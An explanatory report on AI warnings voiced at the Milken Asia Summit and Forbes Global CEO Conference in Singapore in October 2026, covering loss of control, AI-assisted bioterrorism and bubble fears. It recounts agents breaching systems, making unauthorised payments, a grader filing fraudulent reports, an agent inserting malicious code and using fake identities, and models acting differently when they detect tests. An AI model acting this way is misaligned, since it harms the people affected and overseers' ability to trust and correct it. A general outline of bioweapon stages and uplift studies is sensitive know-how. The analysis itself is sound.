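# The warnings about AI at two Singapore conferences in October 2026

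## The two conferences and what was said there

On 7 October 2026 two business conferences opened in Singapore, the Milken Institute Asia Summit and the Forbes Global CEO Conference, and speakers at both warned about artificial intelligence. Some feared that people would lose control of AI systems, or that terrorists would use them to design diseases. Others worried that investors would lose money they had put into the technology. Reuters covered the remarks in one story and said they showed "a cautious shift in mood around the AI trade". The speakers were politicians, investors and the founder of a drug company, and none of them builds AI models for a living. Their remarks matter mainly because the audience included many people who decide where large sums of money go.

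### The events

The Milken Institute is a nonprofit American think tank founded by the financier Michael Milken. It launched its Asia Summit in 2014 and, according to TTGmice's *STB and Milken Institute ink MoU*, has agreed with the Singapore Tourism Board to keep the event in the city until 2028. The 13th summit ran from 7 to 9 October at the Four Seasons Hotel under the theme "Leading with Intelligence". In a news release of 30 July, the Milken Institute (2026) said it expected more than 1,500 chief executives, investors, officials and philanthropists, and around 80 speeches, panels and private roundtables. Its event page, *Asia Summit 2026* (2026), lists a separate track on AI innovation, investment and sovereignty. Some speakers were there for subjects other than AI, including the head of a Formula One team and the actor Daniel Dae Kim.

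The institute had set aside Friday, 9 October, for its main AI programme, on where capital was going and how AI businesses make money. Reuters published its report on Wednesday, so its account of the mood comes from the summit's opening day, before most of the sessions on AI investment.

Forbes, the American business magazine, runs the other event. Forbes (2014) described it as an annual meeting of some 400 chief executives, tycoons, entrepreneurs and investors, then in its 14th year. Forbes (2025) records the 23rd conference in Jakarta, under the theme "The World Pivots". The conference returned to Singapore in 2026 and was held at the Shangri-La hotel on 7 and 8 October. The overall theme for 2026 is unclear. A press release from the Thai cement maker SCG, LiveNews.co.nz's *SCG Shares Perspectives on Innovation and AI* (2026), gives it as "Faster Turns, Breaking Limits", but also uses those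 words as the name of a panel, which is probably what they were. SCG's chief executive spoke on that panel about innovation and low-carbon cement.

### Who warned of what

Reuters quoted four people on 7 October. This section also includes Singapore's prime minister, who spoke a day later, because he touched on nearly everything they had raised.

- Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told the Milken summit that "loss of control is a real threat" and that governments or other groups might use AI to build new weapons.
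- Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, founder and chairperson of the Indian biopharmaceutical company Biocon, told the Forbes conference that bad actors could use AI to design new viruses. She also called AI a force for good.
- Rohit Sipahimalani, chief investment officer of Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, spoke about what could end the rally in AI shares.
- Ray Dalio, founder of the American hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, warned about debt, interest rates and an AI bubble.
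- Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, said at the Forbes conference on 8 October that no boom is forever, and named both loss of control and attacks by rogue actors as dangers.

Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan trained as an eye surgeon, and in April he told a gathering of fund managers that he felt like an impostor among them. In the same speech, he passed on a former president's advice to him in cabinet to look after the downside first (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Opening Address by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*).

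Wong made his remarks in a conversation with Steve Forbes, the magazine's editor-in-chief, on the second and final day of the conference, according to Tan (2026) in *Singapore will deepen regional connections as Asean chair in 2027*. News outlets emphasized different parts of the conversation. The Straits Times report, Devaraj (2026), in *S’pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely*, led with workers and unions and put the warning about the boom much further down. The broadcaster CNA, in *‘No boom is forever’* (2026), put the warning in its headline, along with the word "correction", a market term for a fall in prices. The Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao, in *黄循财总理：AI增长不会永久持续 我国要把握机遇增强能力* (2026), similarly reported Wong's view that the market will adjust eventually and that nobody can predict who will suffer when it does.

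### Where the account comes from

Almost everything published about the warnings of 7 October comes from one Reuters story. The Canadian business channel BNN Bloomberg posted it that evening, Singapore time, as *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026), with Reuters in the byline. The Singapore news site AsiaOne (2026) ran it the next morning under the same headline. The remark about a "cautious shift in mood" is therefore Reuters' judgement, which neither BNN Bloomberg nor anyone else reached independently.

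As background, Reuters also noted that the heads of leading American AI labs had called in September for slower development, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned to warn buyers of its shares about existential risks. Share prices were at record highs that week. Four speakers are limited evidence for a claim about investors in general, and only Sipahimalani and Dalio invest for a living.

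*‘Biggest paradigm shift since WWII’* (Low, 2026), in Singapore's Business Times, gives a more optimistic account of a Forbes session held the same Wednesday, "A Brave New Risky World". Mazumdar-Shaw was on the panel with the heads of the hotel group Banyan, the accountancy firm PwC, the investment firm Gateway Partners and FedEx's airline. Banyan's Ho Kwon Ping named AI, climate change and a "civilisational reset" as three forces behind a vast change in the world, and saw opportunities in that change for small countries. Mazumdar-Shaw talked about India as a technology partner, and V Shankar of Gateway Partners talked about air passengers returning to the Middle East after the war there. None of this contradicts Reuters, but it shows how much the impression a report gives depends on which remarks the reporter includes.

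Recordings could settle some of this. The Milken Institute promised to broadcast its public panels live, and its event page offers sessions to watch on demand. The private roundtables, where investors may well have been franker, left no public record. For written transcripts the position is poorer, although all three bodies concerned have published such things before:

- The Milken Institute put out a transcript of the 2025 opening session, Chan's *Opening Remarks by Chan Chun Sing* (2025).
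- Singapore's foreign ministry posts Balakrishnan's speeches, including the one to the fund managers in April.
- The prime minister's office released an edited transcript when Wong last took part in a Forbes dialogue of this kind, the Prime Minister's Office Singapore's *DPM Lawrence Wong at the Forbes Global CEO Conference Gala Dinner 2022* (2022).

Transcripts of Balakrishnan's Milken session and Wong's 2026 dialogue were not easy to find in early December, though either may exist. The Straits Times did include a video of Wong in its report. The lack of a transcript matters more for Balakrishnan, because Reuters printed his best-known sentence, about people who claim absolute control over their AI agents, with an ellipsis in the middle. Without the full text, readers can't tell what he said there or what question he was answering.

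### The terms

An imaginary company that owns data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI models run, illustrates most of the financial vocabulary. An investor who buys its shares because she expects demand for AI to grow is taking part in the AI trade, which means buying shares, debt and private stakes in companies that investors expect to profit from AI. "Trade" here means a bet that many people have made at once. The trade is unwinding if many of them sell at about the same time and their selling makes the price drop quickly.

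The company now spends $10 billion on a new data centre before the centre earns any income. This is capital spending, which is money spent on assets that last for years, unlike electricity. If the centre earns $12 billion over its life after running costs, the gain is $2 billion and the return on investment is 20 per cent. If it earns only $8 billion, the company loses $2 billion. A rival with cheaper chips could cause that loss even if nothing went wrong with the AI.

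To pay for the building, the company may borrow by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can sell on to one another. Suppose a bond pays $105 a year from now. Someone who buys it for $100 earns 5 per cent. If the price falls to $98, the next buyer earns a little over 7 per cent. This yearly return at the current price is called the bond yield. It matters to the company because new lenders will also want about 7 per cent, or they will buy the old bond instead. A data centre that returns 6 per cent a year is worth building if the company can borrow at 5 per cent, but it loses money if the company has to borrow at 7 per cent.

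A bubble is a market in which prices stand well above what the assets' likely future earnings justify, and stay there because buyers expect them to rise further. Say a company's likely profits would justify $50 a share, and people pay $150 because they hope to sell at $200. The $50 is only a forecast, and if profits turn out three times as large, $150 was a fair price. People can therefore disagree in good faith about whether a market is in a bubble. BNN Bloomberg's page for the Reuters story had a trailer for one of the channel's own programmes above the first paragraph. In it Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, argues that AI is not in a bubble, at least not yet, partly because shares such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were cheap by their own historical standards.

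The safety debate also uses the term "AI agent" for an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with little human input. CNA's *Could rogue AI agents evade Singapore's safety guardrails?* (2026) gives the example of booking a flight. An ordinary chatbot suggests flights and leaves the rest to the traveller, while an agent searches the airline's site, picks a seat and pays. Both the convenience and the danger come from the fact that no person checks each step before it happens.

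An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that killed ten million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not qualify, because the survivors could recover. Conference speakers use the word "existential" more freely, so the word alone is weak evidence that a speaker was predicting extinction. Mazumdar-Shaw said that "the real existential threat is bioterrorism," yet most imaginable bioterrorist attacks would fall far short of ending humanity.

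### By AI, with AI, on AI

In one sentence of its story, Reuters listed autonomous systems that escape human control, bioweapons designed with AI's help, and spending that never pays off. The list is a fair summary of the day, but as a description of "the risk of AI" it combines three problems that have different causes and that different people would have to prevent.

Harm done by AI is unintended by any person. It occurs when someone gives a system a legitimate task and the system does something else, or does the task by unacceptable means. *Could humans lose control of the future to AI?* (Ng, 2026) mentions small cases that have already occurred, in which AI systems got into restricted information, acted without authorisation and sent false reports. The extreme form of this harm is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Preventing it is largely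 the job of the companies that train and run the systems.

Misuse of AI requires a person who intends harm. If a group asks a model to help it make a new pathogen and the model does so, the model has obeyed. An obedient system is, if anything, more useful to such a group than one that ignores instructions, so engineers could solve the whole problem of control without reducing the risk of bioterrorism. Restricting who may use a model and which questions it will answer helps, together with the older work of police and public health services.

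Investors can lose money on AI if customers pay less than the builders of data centres had hoped, even without an accident or wrongdoing. The loss falls first on shareholders and lenders, and may then spread to people who own no AI shares. This risk is separate from whether the technology is safe, because investors could be ruined by a harmless AI industry or grow rich, at least for a while, from a dangerous one.

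These categories can overlap, since a criminal might set an agent to work and then find that he cannot stop it either. Wong treated loss of control and rogue actors as a single aspect of AI safety, and according to Devaraj he wanted international rules for both, perhaps under the United Nations. He left everyday uses such as driverless cars to the regulators of each sector. He discussed the boom separately, as a matter of growth and jobs.

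The evidence also differs in kind. Share prices and bond yields are available every working day, and companies publish their capital spending every quarter, so a claim about a bubble can be checked regularly against new figures, even if they never quite settle it. There is no such data on catastrophes that have not happened, so a minister who warns of losing control of AI has to argue from laboratory tests, minor incidents and how the systems work.

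## Vivian Balakrishnan on losing control of AI agents

At the Milken summit, Vivian Balakrishnan said that anyone who professes absolute control over an autonomous agent "obviously doesn't know what he's talking about", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He concluded that loss of control is a real threat. Few people who build agents would dispute his first claim, but the second is broader and depends on what he meant by losing control. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence for it if he meant that an agent will sometimes do damage before its owner can stop it, but much weaker evidence if he meant that people may one day be unable to stop AI systems at all.

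The remark came in an on-stage conversation with Richard Ditizio, the Milken Institute's chief executive. Much of the conversation was about Singapore's coming year as chair of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. *S’pore to deepen integration, widen external ties as ASEAN chair in 2027* (Devaraj, 2026) covers that subject and omits the remark about agents. The gap in Reuters' quotation matters less because Balakrishnan had set out his views more fully eleven days earlier, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 26 September. He named three dangers: loss of control of autonomous systems, rogue actors who use AI to make weapons, and political and economic disruption. Garekar (2026) reported the speech at length in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

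### The argument in four steps

Two sentences from a stage are not a full argument, but a fair reconstruction would go like this:

1. Agents act without a person approving each step.
2. Nobody can fully predict what they will do.
3. People and companies are giving them access to real systems, such as email, payments and databases.
4. So some agents will do serious harm, and people will not be able to stop them in time.

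The first step is close to true by definition, though people can choose how much freedom to give an agent. A user can insist on approving every payment, for example. The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) points out that without such a check, an assistant that misunderstands its owner could spend money, send an email or cancel a booking before the owner notices. But someone who has to approve two hundred steps a day will soon click "yes" without reading. And where several agents work together, there may be nobody to ask. Techgoondu's *governance trust and the rise of agentic ai* (2026), on a technology summit in Singapore in May, describes settings with many agents "that no single human oversees in real time".

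The second step is also sound. Developers train an agent's model by rewarding good results, rather than writing the agent's behaviour line by line. They then test the model to find out what it does, but the tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of. Training can also reward the wrong thing. In September, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, gave the example of an automated scoring program that misses a cheat and rewards the model anyway, which makes the model more likely to cheat again.

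People can still control things they cannot predict. A bank doesn't know what each cashier will do, so it limits how much cash is in the till. Similarly, an agent that can only read a calendar can't empty a bank account, however strangely it behaves.

Control therefore depends mostly on the third step, access. Commercial pressure works against caution here, because an agent that can't reach anything is of little use. Limits on access also have to hold, and in 2026 agents several times gained access that nobody had given them.

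### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, keeps a public page of cases in which its models acted without authorisation. It set up the page after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. Chesterman writes in *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026) that OpenAI's systems had evaded technical controls during cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Straits Times' *A ‘human in the loop’ isn’t enough* (2026), an OpenAI agent's hacking spree in July went on for days without company officials noticing.

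OpenAI had published six reports when ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) appeared in mid-September. By 16 October there were 19, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported. The jump shows OpenAI catching up on its disclosures, and says little about how often agents misbehave. The earliest case was from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The cases include these:

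- In June, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical. OpenAI classed the case as "critical".
- Also in June, a model that was looking up public data went on to get into internal systems and change them. OpenAI classed this as critical too.
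- On 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September.
- On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

The last of these did no obvious damage, but it may be the most troubling. Staff at a large lab can't check everything their models do, so they use other models to help. The automated grader in the hospital case did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem, and in the October case the grader itself misbehaved.

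A second set of incidents affected the Australian government. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Siew (2026), in *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle*, cited the breaches of Australian government websites in asking whether AI companies have full control of their technology. The Medicare case may already be on OpenAI's list, so adding the two together could count it twice.

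The best-documented case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their public release. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine test of hacking ability. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 (the match with OpenAI's 19 cases is a coincidence). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which is software that anyone may use and improve. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber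 testing* that the agent also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

AISI's own mistakes partly explain the behaviour. It had set some tasks up wrongly, so that they had no apparent solution, and it thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts. It had also not realised that models trained to behave well needed an explicit instruction not to deceive people. These mistakes still support Balakrishnan's second step. AISI exists to anticipate what models might do, yet it told Cyber Daily that the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", and ordinary businesses will set tasks up wrongly far more often.

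AISI published a follow-up study on 23 October that replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. The model attacked just as often when the researchers told it that the target was a real, unrelated person, which suggests that it had not attacked because it thought the scenario was a game. When they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so it could evidently recognise the wrong in the abstract but did not act on this in the middle of a task. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

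### From one agent to AI as a whole

An agent that works unnoticed for days is out of control for those days, because nobody knows to stop it. In that sense, what Balakrishnan warned about had already happened several times before he spoke. But none of these accounts describes an operator who tried to switch an agent off and could not. People were able to act once they noticed, and OpenAI later cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

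A lasting loss of control would take more than this. An agent might keep running on computers that its operator can't reach, or hide well enough that nobody knows it is running. People could also lose control without any agent escaping, if they handed over so many decisions that taking them back became too slow or too expensive. Balakrishnan described something close to this last case at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore on 15 October. Chee (2026), in *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*, reported his warning that AI was playing a growing part in decisions about whether to fire, and that conflicts could now escalate at machine speed, with little time for anyone to step in. A commander could still switch the system off, but might not find out in time that he should.

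The distinction also matters for the law. Chesterman thinks that existing law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, much as it deals with mistakes by other products and employees, and that the hard questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control. A court can make a company pay for a wrongly cancelled booking, but it can do nothing useful about a system that nobody can correct.

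There is a reasonable case that weak control over single agents makes a lasting loss of control more likely. The faults that caused the small incidents, such as training that rewards cheating and monitoring that lags by months, would also cause a large one, and the agents are becoming more capable. In November, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was asking who stays in control as agents gain autonomy, and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) answered that, based on current research, it may be no one. The heads of the leading AI labs had made the stronger claim in September, when they called for a slowdown.

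However, engineers can fix the cause of each incident, and if they do, a hundred small failures don't add up to one large one. The disagreement is about whether oversight will improve faster than the agents do. Past incidents can't settle that, because they show only how the two compared in the middle of 2026.

### Small harms and better tests

The harms were small, somebody caught them, and newer models do better. People who find the concern overblown reasonably cite these facts, but each is less reassuring than it first appears.

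The harms were small partly because the agents were only trying to get a dataset or finish a test. Bypassing a block to get hospital bed numbers causes embarrassment, but an agent that behaved the same way at a power company could cause a blackout. However, AISI had removed protections that ordinary customers would have had, so its results probably overstate how often products on sale would behave like this.

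The incidents took a long time to detect. OpenAI learned of the cryptocurrency payment more than two months after it happened, and an attacker or a more damaging agent could do a great deal in that time. No one knows what share of incidents is detected. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public collection graded by severity, includes 21 incidents that Anthropic disclosed in documents about its own models, three from OpenAI and two that companies shared anonymously. It cautions that there may be "much more severe incidents" that companies did not report or did not catch. Anthropic's count is probably high at least partly because it regularly publishes such incidents. There is no agreed rule about what a company should disclose. When a report exposed another OpenAI incident, the company replied that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour, according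 to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

In AISI's follow-up study, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in the same scenario, which is progress if it carries over to ordinary use. But they also remarked more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

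This makes good test results weaker evidence than they used to be, and they are now the main evidence companies offer that their agents are safe. It doesn't prove that the improvement is fake, since a model may mention the test and behave well for unrelated reasons, and better training could produce both changes. On balance, the incidents support a somewhat weaker claim than step four: agents will sometimes do unauthorised things that people fail to stop in time, and nothing in the record puts a firm limit on how serious those things could be.

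### Rules as brakes

Balakrishnan wants international rules for AI agents. He told the United Nations that "the genie is already out of the bottle" and that it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models (the most capable ones). A fast car, he said, needs good brakes as well as a powerful engine, and anyone who drives beyond their own neighbourhood also needs traffic lights, insurance and seat belts. He called for rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and a way to intervene when they misbehave. He argued that such rules let people go faster because they can trust the machine.

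The car comparison fits a single driver, who controls the brake and has every reason to use it, better than it fits companies in a race. A company that tests its model for six extra months may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. The two reasons Balakrishnan gave against a halt, rivalry and money, are also reasons to expect resistance to any strict rule. He could fairly answer that testing costs a company much less than stopping does, so it is easier to agree on. But the rules that cost companies least may not be the ones that would prevent a serious loss of control.

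At the Milken summit, Ditizio asked Balakrishnan whether the world could still make rules that every country follows. Balakrishnan said it could, though with greater difficulty, and gave the example of the UN High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters that belong to no country. A Singaporean diplomat, Rena Lee, presided over the negotiations. UN members adopted the text by consensus in 2023, and it came into force on 17 January 2026, after more than 80 countries had ratified it.

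The treaty shows that countries can reach consensus even in a bad decade for diplomacy, and that a small country can lead them to it. But it has at least four weaknesses as a model for AI.

The High Seas Treaty took more than seven years to become law after formal negotiations opened in 2018. Seven years before the Milken summit, no company sold anything that resembled today's agents. Tang (2026), Taiwan's cyber ambassador, described this mismatch at a summit in India in February, saying that diplomats think in years while crises in AI unfold in milliseconds.

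The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, so an AI treaty without those two countries would bind almost nobody who matters. By contrast, eighty countries can do a lot for the oceans without the rest, and the High Seas Treaty took effect without US ratification. In June, Lawrence Wong called an American-Chinese agreement on AI governance "a tall order" in the near term, though he found it encouraging that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI safety, according to The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed it again in November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

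Satellites can track a fishing fleet. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but satellites can't show what happens inside them. Anyone can copy a finished model quickly, and once a developer has published a model for free download, no treaty body can recall it.

Few large companies depend on marine life in the high seas for their profits, while AI companies have bet enormous sums on their models.

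Balakrishnan seems to know that one precedent isn't enough. At the UN he suggested exploring a Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, modelled on the UN's climate convention, in which countries agree on principles and institutions first and specific numbers later. That kind of agreement is quicker to sign, but global emissions have risen a good deal since the climate convention of 1992. He also wanted an institution that could do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency do in their fields. The nuclear agency is a closer fit than the oceans because it has inspectors. AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that in the same speech he pointed to the common aviation standards that let 100,000 flights operate safely every day. Aviation is probably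 the most hopeful of his examples, since airlines and manufacturers want safe flights as much as governments do.

Singapore has no frontier lab, and in a contest of raw power it would have little say over the companies that build frontier models. This self-interest helps to explain why Balakrishnan prefers rules that include every state to a private deal between Washington and Beijing, though it doesn't make his argument wrong. Other governments also want international rules. In September, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding international oversight of frontier models in place of self-regulation by companies.

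### A compact with the companies

By 15 October Balakrishnan was also discussing the role of technology companies. He called for "a new compact between governments, technology companies and the wider international community", beginning with a blunt shared assessment of the risks. He said some technology firms are worth more than some UN member states, and that their decisions about who gets access to a model, and with which safeguards, have consequences far beyond national borders. He compared them with the British and Dutch East India Companies, which raised armies and governed territories, but said he hoped today's firms were not the same.

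This fills a gap in the treaty idea, because the companies run the tests and hold the logs, and in several of the 2026 incidents only they could have known that anything had happened. A compact could start quickly, for example with a duty to tell an affected government within days. Under such a rule, Australia would not have waited until September to be told. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, a minister of state for digital development, had already named incident reporting and evaluation as areas where countries could find common ground. The Straits Times has since reported that OpenAI backs Singapore's call for openness about incidents, and that Anthropic will work with Singapore to evaluate models.

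The weakness of a voluntary promise is that a company can abandon it when it becomes expensive. Balakrishnan's precedent, a UN working group on cybersecurity that Singapore chaired from 2021 to 2025, has a similar weakness. The group reached consensus on how states should behave online, but the norms are voluntary, and states still hack one another. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* describes how countries that want firmer rules can set conditions on companies that do business inside their borders. This approach suits Australia better than Singapore, whose domestic market is small.

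### Human control at home

Wong made the same case in more general terms. On 22 September he wrote on social media that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). On 8 October he called for international rules at the Forbes conference. Four days later, at a conference of the Singaporean bank DBS, he spoke about jobs and described AI as an enabler of better lives and not the driving force, according to AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026). None of these remarks covers what a company that wants to use an agent should do.

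Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published voluntary guidance on that in January 2026, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to choose suitable tasks for agents, limit in advance which tools and data they can reach, and specify who is accountable and when a human must approve an action. It also advises them to test agents before use, monitor them afterwards, and train the staff who work with them. The framework warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right.

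This is sensible advice. It assumes that an agent will sometimes surprise its owner and limits the damage the agent can do, as a bank does by limiting the cash in each cashier's till. A firm that let its agent use only approved services would have some protection against unauthorised purchases. But the framework is for organisations that use agents, and the incidents at OpenAI and AISI mostly began earlier, while developers were still training or testing the models, in countries where Singapore has no authority. Even if a hospital in Singapore followed every recommendation, somebody else's agent could still access its records.

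## Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw on AI and bioterrorism

At the Forbes conference, Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw said that "the real existential threat is bioterrorism" and that self-governance would not work, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Both claims are somewhat overstated. AI already gives beginners a lot of help with the knowledge behind a biological weapon, but in the largest laboratory trial it helped little with the practical work, and even a terrible attack would probably leave most of humanity alive. Self-governance has produced some safeguards, though it binds only the companies that volunteer.

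Mazumdar-Shaw trained as a brewer in Australia and founded Biocon in 1978 to make industrial enzymes. The company now makes insulin and other drugs using living cells, so she knows better than most conference speakers how hard it is to produce anything biological in quantity, though that doesn't make her an authority on terrorists or AI models.

At the Milken summit the same day, Vivian Balakrishnan said that both states and non-state groups might use AI to build weapons. Terrorist groups usually lack the skill to make biological weapons. Governments can hire biologists, but they are restrained by fear of retaliation, the danger to their own people and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1975. A chatbot doesn't change these restraints, but Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published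 in September, that even a modest improvement from AI may matter more to a state, because it already has the specialists and laboratories to use it.

### From an intention to an attack

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to get through roughly five stages:

- Knowledge. The attacker has to decide what to make and learn how people make it. This is where a chatbot helps most, because it can explain the scientific literature to someone who couldn't read it alone.
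- Materials. The attacker needs equipment, supplies and something biological to start from. AI can help with a shopping list, but a supplier still has to agree to sell.
- Laboratory skill. Experiments fail constantly, often for reasons that no manual mentions. A model can suggest what went wrong, though it can't hold the pipette.
- Production. The attacker has to make enough of the product and keep it in a usable state. AI might help with planning here too.
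- Release. The attacker has to expose people without being caught first. Researchers have, for good reason, published little about how much AI would help with this.

Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the chances multiply. If a group has a one in five chance of getting through each of the five stages, its chance of getting through all of them is about one in 3,000. If AI made the knowledge stage certain and changed nothing else, the chance would rise to one in 625. If AI instead made success 1.4 times as likely at every stage, the chance would rise to about one in 580. These numbers are invented, and a real group could try again after a failure, but the example shows why a little help at every stage can be as dangerous as perfect help with one, and why tests of knowledge alone can't measure the risk.

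### Chatbots and design tools

A chatbot learns mostly from text and gives advice in words, which makes it more useful to a beginner who needs explanations. A biological design tool learns from protein or gene sequences and produces new ones. It is more useful to an expert, who might use it to make something that doesn't exist in nature, because an amateur wouldn't know what to do with a new sequence.

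Design tools have advanced quickly. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used two of them, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the resulting viruses worked, all harmless to people. The review found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that laboratory tests then confirmed. That is reassuring, but less so than it would be in other fields, because hardly any responsible scientist would run the experiment and nobody who ran it for bad reasons would publish.

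A virus would also need much more than the ability to copy itself to be a weapon. To cause a large epidemic, it would have to infect people, spread between them, make them seriously ill and get past their immune systems, and a new sequence does not guarantee that it can do any of these.

The distinction between chatbots and design tools is becoming less clear, because an AI agent can run specialist software for its user. Chan and colleagues mention a case in which Claude designed new proteins by itself and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked. A beginner with such an agent would no longer need to understand the design tool, but would still face the later stages.

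### What AI adds for a beginner

Models now do better than specialists on some written biology tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model, which dates from 2025, got 43.8 per cent of the answers right, while virologists got 22.1 per cent on questions within their own areas.

Researchers have tested what people can do with AI models, as well as what the models can do alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the ordinary internet. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers also had expert scores for four of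 the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts on harmless tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group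 how to do the tasks.

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core set of tasks. On the easiest of those tasks, growing human cells, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered participants slightly or helped them a lot.

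The trial is the best evidence on hands-on work, and people on both sides tend to overstate it. With only nine successes out of 153, it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. They had planned for much higher success rates, 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The result also doesn't rule out that AI helps people with more experience. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

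The companies' own trials have been smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a trial by Anthropic in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. It also lists an Anthropic laboratory trial that found no evidence of help but had only eight participants.

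Nearly all these results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and the labs have released several generations since. There is little newer evidence. In November 2026 the American company Reflection reported a small trial of its model Beam, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the result was not statistically significant, nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the company's laboratory trials for more capable models were still at an early stage. Reflection wanted to know whether Beam would add to the danger Kimi K3 had already created. This is a fair question for one company, but if every company asks it, each can justify its model by comparing it with the last release, and the total risk still grows.

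### The safeguards that labs switched on

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to the decision. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

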